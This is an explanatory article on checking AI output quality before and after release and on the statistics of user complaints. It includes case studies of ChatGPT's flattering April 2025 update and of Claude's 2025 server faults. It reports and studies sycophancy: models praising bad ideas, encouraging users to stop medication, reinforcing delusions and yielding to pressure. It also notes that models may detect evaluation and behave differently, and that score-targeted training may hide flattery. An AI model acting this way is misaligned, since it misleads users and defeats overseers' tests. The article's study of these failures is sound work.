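# Checking the quality of AI output before and after release, and user feedback as evidence of error

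## What can be checked before and after release

Quality control for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out how often its outputs are wrong and how much the mistakes matter. The organisation behind the system can test it before release, review its outputs after release, or wait for users to complain. This differs from testing ordinary software because a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) can give two different answers to the same question, both fluent but one false.

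A pre-release check is any test that takes place before the public or the intended users depend on a system. For example, before a city puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit, staff might ask it 500 questions, compare each reply with the rules and count the mistakes. A retrospective check examines outputs or decisions the system has already produced in use. Three months after the chatbot's release, a caseworker might pull 500 of its real answers from the logs and mark them the same way.

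Either way, the staff need a ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome against which they judge an output. Here it is the benefit rules as they apply to one household. The staff want to know the error rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone noticed. They also need to know the exposure, which is the number of occasions when an error could have happened. Forty wrong answers in May and eighty in June don't show that the chatbot got worse if it also answered twice as many questions in June.

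The city could track whether the tenants the chatbot told to apply received the money. This is outcome monitoring, the continuing measurement of what happens after people use the outputs. Or the city could count complaints. A complaint here means any report by a user or affected person that an output was wrong or bad, including a thumbs-down or a formal appeal.

### The order in which a developer checks

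A developer usually starts by running evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure a model's quality. The 500 benefit questions can serve as an evaluation if the staff decide in advance what counts as a right answer. Because the tasks stay the same, the developer can use them to compare the old and new versions of the model.

Marking by hand is slow, so developers often use another AI model instead. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured a weakness in this approach. They planted a mistake in good answers, then had a model revise each answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment on the mistake and once without. When only the revision with the comment fixed the mistake, an AI judge preferred that revision in 80.9% of cases if a small model had done the revising, but in only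 54.6% if a stronger one had. Mistakes that a strong model can't fix without help tend to be ones that a strong model also misses when marking.

The next check is expert testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), experienced staff at the company, which makes ChatGPT, spend a good deal of time talking to each new model before launch, in sessions they call "vibe checks". OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, and for its most capable models, people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful output, which is known as red teaming. An expert can follow up on an odd reply, which a fixed list of tasks doesn't allow. But experts are few, and they often report an impression. A manager has no common scale for weighing a colleague's unease against a good test score.

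The developer then tests the system with some of the public. In an A/B test, it shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond, for instance in their ratings or in how much they keep using the product. Random assignment during the same period means that outside events should affect both groups about equally. If the city instead compared this week's users of a new chatbot with last week's users of the old one, a letter sent to all tenants on Monday could account for the whole difference.

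In a staged rollout, also called canarying, the developer releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for people who run large web services, gives the example of a defect that breaks 20% of the requests it affects. If only 5% of traffic receives the change, the defect breaks 1% of requests overall. The trial has to be large and long enough to include a representative sample of users' requests, which is difficult for a firm that releases changes every day.

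A staged rollout is less effective for chatbots than for web services. In Google's example, engineers watch the error codes that a server returns when a request fails, and software can count those by the second. When a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong income limit, the server returns no such code and records the request as successful. A staged rollout will therefore catch crashes quickly, but it will catch false answers only if somebody reads them or users object.

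For the people in the trial group, an A/B test or staged rollout is already a release, because they are real users who depend on the answers as much as everyone else will later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US government's standards institute, defines the period after deployment as beginning when a system enters "at least partial working operation". *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists A/B tests among the checks after deployment, though it treats before and after as a continuum.

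### The case for checking early

The best argument for early checks is that some harm is permanent. A tenant who is wrongly told that their income is too high does not apply, falls behind with the rent and may lose the flat. Correcting the chatbot later will not get the flat back. The tenant is also unlikely to complain, because they believe the answer was right.

Testing on users also raises the issue of consent. People who ask a city website about their rent have not volunteered for an experiment, and those in the trial group of an A/B test may not know that they are being tested on. A developer who skips laboratory testing and relies on users to find the faults shifts the burden of testing onto them.

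Developers also have more options for fixing a system before launch. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that once a system is live, its developers must correct it too quickly to retrain the whole model. They also describe a race in which companies put immediate deployment ahead of careful evaluation. A check before launch counters that pressure only if a bad result can stop the launch.

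Before release, testers can choose questions whose answers they know. After release, the ground truth often arrives late or costs too much to establish, and sometimes it never arrives. Experts told Rao and colleagues that the lack of ground truth was one of the main obstacles to monitoring.

### What only real use brings out

Real people ask different questions from the ones testers choose. A tester posing as a tenant might ask for the income limit for a household of two, while a real tenant might explain that a partner moved out in March, the children stay half the week and the new job pays by the shift, then ask whether that changes anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in tests before deployment and in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set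 of more than 300,000 real interactions.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so a multiple-choice test alone gives a wrong picture of a model that people will use in some other way. Rao and colleagues report that some models have been able to detect when someone is evaluating them, so these models may behave differently at other times.

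Tests before release can also miss errors simply because they are rare. Suppose the chatbot fails under one combination of circumstances that occurs once in 100,000 questions. A test of 1,000 typical questions has about a 1% chance of including it. In a national service that gives a million answers a day, it would occur about ten times daily.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how well it performs on them. If the government raises the income limit every April, even a carefully written test set from February will still list the old figure as correct until someone updates it.

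Users also find faults that nobody thought to test for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, call these "unknown unknowns" and cite the April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users as their example. But social media favour faults that make a funny or alarming post, and a dull mistake that affects a few hundred tenants with irregular shifts will not spread widely.

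Checks after release depend on records that organisations often realise too late they needed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that facts about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start. For example, a city that deleted its chatbot's logs every week cannot check how the chatbot performed last winter.

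Even when records are available, people can disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk of reoffending regardless of race. A tool can meet one of these standards of fairness and fail the other on the same data.

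### The price of a late discovery

If the worry about checking late is the damage done in the meantime, that damage has a simple measure:

extra bad outputs = extra error rate × outputs per day × days until the fix

An extra percentage point of error on a million outputs a day produces 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 30 = 300,000 bad outputs in 30 days. Those days include both the time before anyone notices the problem and the time engineers spend repairing it. If the repair takes two days, 280,000 of the bad outputs occur before anyone notices.

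A staged rollout reduces the total number of bad outputs, but if the developer relies on complaints to detect a fault, it doesn't reduce the number sent before detection. Suppose the reporting rate, the share of errors that lead to a complaint, is 2%. A developer who waits for 100 genuine complaints before acting will have sent out about 5,000 bad outputs by then, whether to 5% of users over ten days or to everyone in half a day. The staged rollout still prevents many bad outputs during the repair, because fewer users have the new version. It also leaves a comparison group on the old version, and comparing the two groups may reveal the fault sooner than complaints do.

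The formula also applies to waiting, so it doesn't always favor delay. If the new version's error rate is one percentage point lower than the old version's, holding it back for 30 more days of tests leads to the same 300,000 extra bad outputs, this time from the version already in use. The formula also gives every error equal weight, although ten thousand wrong opening hours matter less than ten wrongful evictions. If a system can cause evictions, early checks are justified even when the number of errors is small.

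### The arithmetic of complaints

User complaints are easy to collect as evidence of error, but also easy to misread. Their value depends on the error rate *e*, the reporting rate *c* and the false-complaint rate *f*. The false-complaint rate is the share of correct outputs that draw a complaint because the user misunderstood, disliked the answer or hit the wrong button.

Out of all outputs, a share *ec* are wrong and draw a complaint, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* are right and draw one all the same. So the share of complaints that reflect real errors is

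*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Let *e* be 5%, *c* 2% and *f* 0.1%. Only about 51% of complaints are then about wrong answers. Users are twenty times as likely to complain about a wrong answer as about a right one, but there are nineteen times as many right answers. The table shows the calculation for a million outputs, at this error rate and at twice the rate.

| Per million outputs | Error rate 5% | Error rate 10% |
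|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| True complaints | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| False complaints | 950 | 900 |
| All complaints | 1,950 | 2,900 |
| Share of complaints that are true | 51% | 69% |

Errors have doubled, but complaints have risen by only 49%, because some complaints are about correct answers. These false complaints decrease slightly when quality falls, since there are fewer correct answers to complain about. A manager who assumes that errors also rose by 49% would underestimate the increase by about half.

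Nobody has a general figure for *c*, but all the evidence suggests it is low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. Of some 36,000 conversation turns, about 200 (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Yet when the researchers had a model classify the tone of what the developers typed next, about 7% of turns were negative, so developers expressed most of their annoyance without clicking either button. Annoyance is not proof of error, as the researchers acknowledge, since a user can be annoyed by a correct answer and pleased with a subtly wrong one.

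In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, 34.6% of those who explained why they gave no feedback did not know they could, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 products and found feedback tools that were hard to locate, unclearly worded and of little evident value to users. When a chat assistant lost track of the conversation, participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) withdrew rather than continue correcting it.

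Users sometimes downvote correct output. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined all 283 downvotes that users gave to an AI reviewer's comments on research papers, 41 of which came from one user's upload. Excluding those, the largest category, at 33.9%, was comments that raised a mistaken objection. Some of the other downvoted comments were correct, though often trivial. An AI model sorted the comments and nobody asked the users for their reasons, so the figure is rough. Negative feedback can also reflect personal preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest was like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should have been vegan.

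A lack of complaints is weak evidence of quality. If the city's chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, then at a reporting rate of 2% there is about a 36% chance that none of the 50 tenants complains. The true chance is probably higher, because people are least likely to report an error when they cannot tell that they have been misled. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that systems for reporting harm depend on users who recognise the harm at the time.

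A rise in complaints also understates a rise in errors, as long as people's readiness to complain stays the same. That readiness may change. If a newspaper story about the chatbot doubled the reporting rate from 2% to 4% while quality stayed the same, complaints per million outputs would go from 1,950 to 2,950, almost exactly what a doubling of errors would produce.

The number of complaints alone does not determine the error rate. If *K* is the number of complaints per output, rearranging the formula gives *e* = (*K* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). With 1,950 complaints per million outputs and the values above, the error rate is 5%. If the reporting rate *c* were 1% instead of 2%, the same number of complaints would imply an error rate of 10.6%. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, derive the same relation for groups within a population and note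 that nobody can estimate the reporting rates from the reports themselves.

They do find that reports can show whether one group fares worse than the rest, provided the administrator knows each group's share of all users. Suppose tenants with irregular hours file 1.75 times as many complaints as their share of users would predict. If they file at most 25% more complaints per error than the average user, then errors affect them at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. This result depends on the 25% limit, which needs separate evidence.

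The city can estimate the overall error rate by checking a random sample of answers instead of waiting for complaints. If a caseworker checks 500 answers drawn at random and finds 25 wrong, the estimate of *e* is about 5%, and it doesn't depend on whether users report errors. At that rate, a million outputs would contain about 50,000 errors. If colleagues then review the complaints and find 1,000 justified ones per million outputs, the city can divide 1,000 by 50,000 to estimate that users report about 2% of errors.

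## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it began to roll the update back three days after completing the release. The company had evaluated the new version, had experts test it and run an A/B test. It published an account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May. Sycophancy is the field's word for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

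### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April and published few details because it expected users to notice little difference.

Users began complaining about the update at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users complained ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One person jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got an encouraging answer. Dai and colleagues report that the new version encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories.

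OpenAI's staff watched usage figures and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery but did not change the model itself. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

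The earlier version flattered people too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of those updates was the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Similarly, an A/B test against a version that already flatters can show only the additional flattery.

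### What each check showed

Engineers had built many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

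OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also included questions about suicide and health, but did not focus on excessive praise of sincere users.

None of these evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

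To test for flattery, a tester can ask the model to comment on a poem, ask again after adding that they really like it, and count how often the comments become kinder. The poem is the same, so a consistent difference must come from the user's stated opinion. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a test of this kind on poems, arguments and mathematical work, using GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model. In 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, an AI judge found the comments more positive after the user said they liked the work. If the user's opinion had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

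The expert testers noticed something wrong, though accounts differ on what. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model was slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three of them said the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether anyone identified the problem before launch, but in both, testers disliked the way the model talked.

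OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision.

The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show how often such doubts are right. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine, their unease is a poor reason to stop a launch. To learn how reliable testers' doubts are, a company would have to record them before every release and compare them with what happened, including for the releases that went well.

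### How approval became a training signal

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training.

After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, OpenAI has it write several responses to a prompt. Scoring systems then rate each response, for example on whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users would like it. Each of these ratings is a reward signal. The training process combines them, giving each a weight, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and the others less likely.

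Each signal makes up part of the total score, so adding one reduces the influence of the others. Suppose a user shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. The invented scores in the table show how adding a signal can change which reply is preferred, even though the replies stay the same.

| Reply | Quality score | User approval score | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 50% |
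|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

With these scores, the flattering reply ranks first when approval counts for more than a third of the total, even if nobody wants a flattering model.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes made at once had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the problem more directly to feedback. They report that teams analysing the update found training had given too much weight to exchanges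 that users liked.

User approval then helped the model pass its A/B test. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two responses users preferred side by side, and how they used the product. The test didn't simply reuse the training data, since its clicks could come from different people, but a user who enjoys flattery will approve of it in both. Training had pushed the model towards whatever users like, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. A larger test would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the model's praise was deserved.

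OpenAI still says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That can be true even though the update failed, since users may never give a thumbs-down to an error that pleases them. Someone who is told that a flawed business plan is brilliant will click thumbs-up or nothing. Training on these clicks therefore corrects errors that annoy users but reinforces errors they like. Thumbs-down clicks are still a good way to choose conversations for a person to read, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the answer was right.

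### Experiments on agreeable answers

This explanation assumes that people favour responses that agree with them, and researchers had reason to think so well before the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which learn from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. The models often favoured well-written sycophantic answers that affirmed a common misconception over accurate ones that contradicted the user.

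*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. About 1,600 imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. The other 800 or so spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

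Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. People trusted a reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI instead of a human, but it influenced them just as much.

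Every reply in these experiments either endorsed the user's conduct or disapproved of it, so the experiments can't show how people would rate a neutral answer. The ground truth was a crowd's moral judgment, and another crowd might have judged differently.

In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An A/B test that measures whether users come back would therefore count this preference even though the users don't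 attribute it to better advice.

Naveed and Fain compared accuracy with approval by giving GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline didn't specify a manner. All four versions got about 53 or 54% of ordinary knowledge questions right, so the instructions hadn't changed how much the model knew. The researchers then tested each version on truthfulness questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

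Next, 200 people each discussed contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On average, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get comments on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

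Naveed and Fain point out that the accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks. Nobody rated a version after noticing an error in its answers, and questions about a four-day week have no correct answer. The accuracy-first version may also have received lower ratings because it sounded less warm, since the instructions changed both its tone and how readily it disagreed.

There is good evidence that people prefer approval, but weaker evidence that they prefer a factual error to the truth. The difference matters less than it seems for a developer who relies on ratings, because a user who can't tell that an answer is wrong will rate it on other grounds, including how pleasant it was. The results also suggest that there is a limit to how much approval a model can gain by being agreeable, since GPT-5.4-mini was already agreeable and making it more so won no extra approval.

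### What the buttons leave out

A thumbs-up does not record why the user clicked it. Frik and colleagues studied this problem with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 popular AI products and found that 32 asked users for feedback. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each scored the feedback tools of three products on eleven criteria. Finally, 13 eBay customers tried a new feedback form in hour-long interviews, imagining that an AI feature had failed in a particular way.

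The customers readily used the thumb buttons for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When the imagined problem was more serious, such as a harmful answer, some looked instead for a menu or a link to customer support, because they saw the buttons as a simple vote. A count of thumbs-down clicks may therefore miss some of the worst faults, even ones that users have noticed.

Customers also disagreed about what they were rating. Some thought they were rating the answer, and others the feature as a whole. Interpretations varied even more when the answer combined text with a list of products. A developer who treats every click as a rating of one answer will misinterpret some of them.

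Most products asked for details after a thumbs-down, but fewer did so after a thumbs-up. This is a serious gap for detecting sycophancy, because without those details the developer can't tell whether users liked an answer because it was correct or because it made them feel good. The lists of reasons that products offered always covered matters such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered bias or harm.

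Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, which customers understood and mostly preferred to alternatives such as a five-star scale. After the thumbs, the form would offer a short list of reasons and a text box, both optional. It would also have a separate "Report a problem" link for serious cases. The study was small, though, and didn't measure whether the new form brings in more accurate reports from people using a live product. Better forms also help only users who suspect a fault, and someone enjoying undeserved praise has no reason to tick "misleading".

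### Why public complaints worked

Dai and colleagues explain why social media users caught the fault within days. The flattery appeared to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, so people from many backgrounds had their own examples to share, and funny or alarming screenshots were easy to produce. Some users wrote absurd or provocative prompts to see how far the model would go, which amounted to informal red teaming. Others noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks.

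Anyone who doubted a post could check it by typing in a bad idea. The fault appeared for almost everyone, so OpenAI could easily confirm it without using the formula in the previous section to estimate an error rate from the number of complaints. The complaints didn't show that most users disliked the update. The A/B test suggested the opposite, and people who post about ChatGPT are not a random sample of its users. OpenAI could still act on the complaints because it had already decided, in its Model Spec, that models should not flatter people.

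OpenAI took much longer to recognise a related fault. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

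Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One accountant came to believe he was living in a computer simulation. The parents of a California teenager who died by suicide in April sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports a later analysis of such chats, in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional beliefs.

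These conversations were harder to report than the April flattery because they were private and long. A screenshot of one reply showed little, and a stranger couldn't reproduce it. The people affected were the least likely to object, since they believed what the chatbot told them. Many of the emails to Altman were in effect praise.

They were also a small proportion of users. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million users, but only about seven in a test group of 10,000. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but seven people in 10,000 are too few for an average satisfaction score to have revealed the problem, especially if they were satisfied.

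Frequent use could even have made the problem look like success. Before the update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those with the worst mental and social outcomes had on average used it most. Heavy use was not necessarily the cause, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Still, a higher rate of daily return, one of the results in HH's favour, was not by itself good news.

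OpenAI might have learned earlier from public posts that people were using ChatGPT in this way. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An analyst could have seen this trend almost as it happened, but the posts would not have shown how common such use was among all users. A year after that release, OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

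### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence against it was only an impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to an early test phase.

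In training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, OpenAI also scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy in a random sample of responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Unlike thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, this test did not depend on whether users liked the responses.

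The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against a sycophancy score may teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice. It accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but expects the approach to fail in the long term. As with the thumbs ratings, a good score proves less once it has been used as a training target. Users' impressions can't settle the matter either, as TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found Reddit users divided over whether ChatGPT now flatters less or only hides it better.

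Tests by outsiders are more useful here, because OpenAI didn't train on their scores. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, published the largest in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less obvious cases, such as role-play about suicide. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports another simulation, in which a newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude responded cautiously while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions.

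Long conversations are still a harder test than single messages. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small experiment on models from other companies. The models correctly criticised delusional claims shown on their own but affirmed the same claims during a conversation. When prompted to be honest, they pushed back, then drifted into agreement again within a few turns. An evaluation that uses single messages could therefore overrate a model's behaviour in long chats. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has since run extended simulated conversations about self-harm, in which its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

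Ordinary agreeableness has been harder to remove. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions gave the answer that matched the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time. A model that ignored the user's view would do so 50% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and they didn't test it inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI trained it after promising to deal with sycophancy.

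Some users also wanted the old behaviour back. They found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. The Spanish broadcaster Telecinco's report *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it for paying subscribers after many complaints, and finally removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo attached to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

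## Complaints about declining quality in Claude, 2025 and 2026

Users of Claude, Anthropic's model, have twice complained that its answers seemed worse than a few weeks earlier. The problem seemed to affect only some people, and only some of the time, so it was harder to confirm than ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which anyone could check in a minute. Both times Anthropic eventually found real faults, six in all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first episode, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the second.

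| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest next word dropped | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 17 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
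| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### Server faults in August and September 2025

The 2025 faults were in the software that passes each request to a chip and turns the model's calculations into text, and did not change the model itself. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and programming interface (API) or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A change that works on one chip or service can fail on another.

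The first fault appeared while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, that could take in much longer documents. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which made those answers worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

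About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. This is much higher than the original rate of 0.8% of messages, partly because each person sends many messages. At that rate, someone who sent 50 messages would have had a 33% chance of at least one error if the errors were random. In practice they were clustered, because follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got one poor answer after another while their colleagues saw nothing unusual. The problem was smaller on Amazon's cloud, where the share of misrouted messages peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

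The second fault came from a wrong setting on Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that rarely belongs in an answer, so a reply to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third problem came from a repair. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks at random among the most likely ones. On Google's hardware, this calculation runs on several chips at once, and their results have to be compared. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 because they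 thought they had fixed the cause.

It had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the top tokens, and for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and later undid the change for Opus 3, a larger one, because users' reports fitted the same pattern. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. Anthropic then switched to the exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

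Users began reporting poor answers in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August, when the reports became more frequent and didn't stop. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a notice saying that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found and resolved two bugs, and that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The full account, published eight days later, gave the figures of 16% and 30% and reported that the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

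### Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

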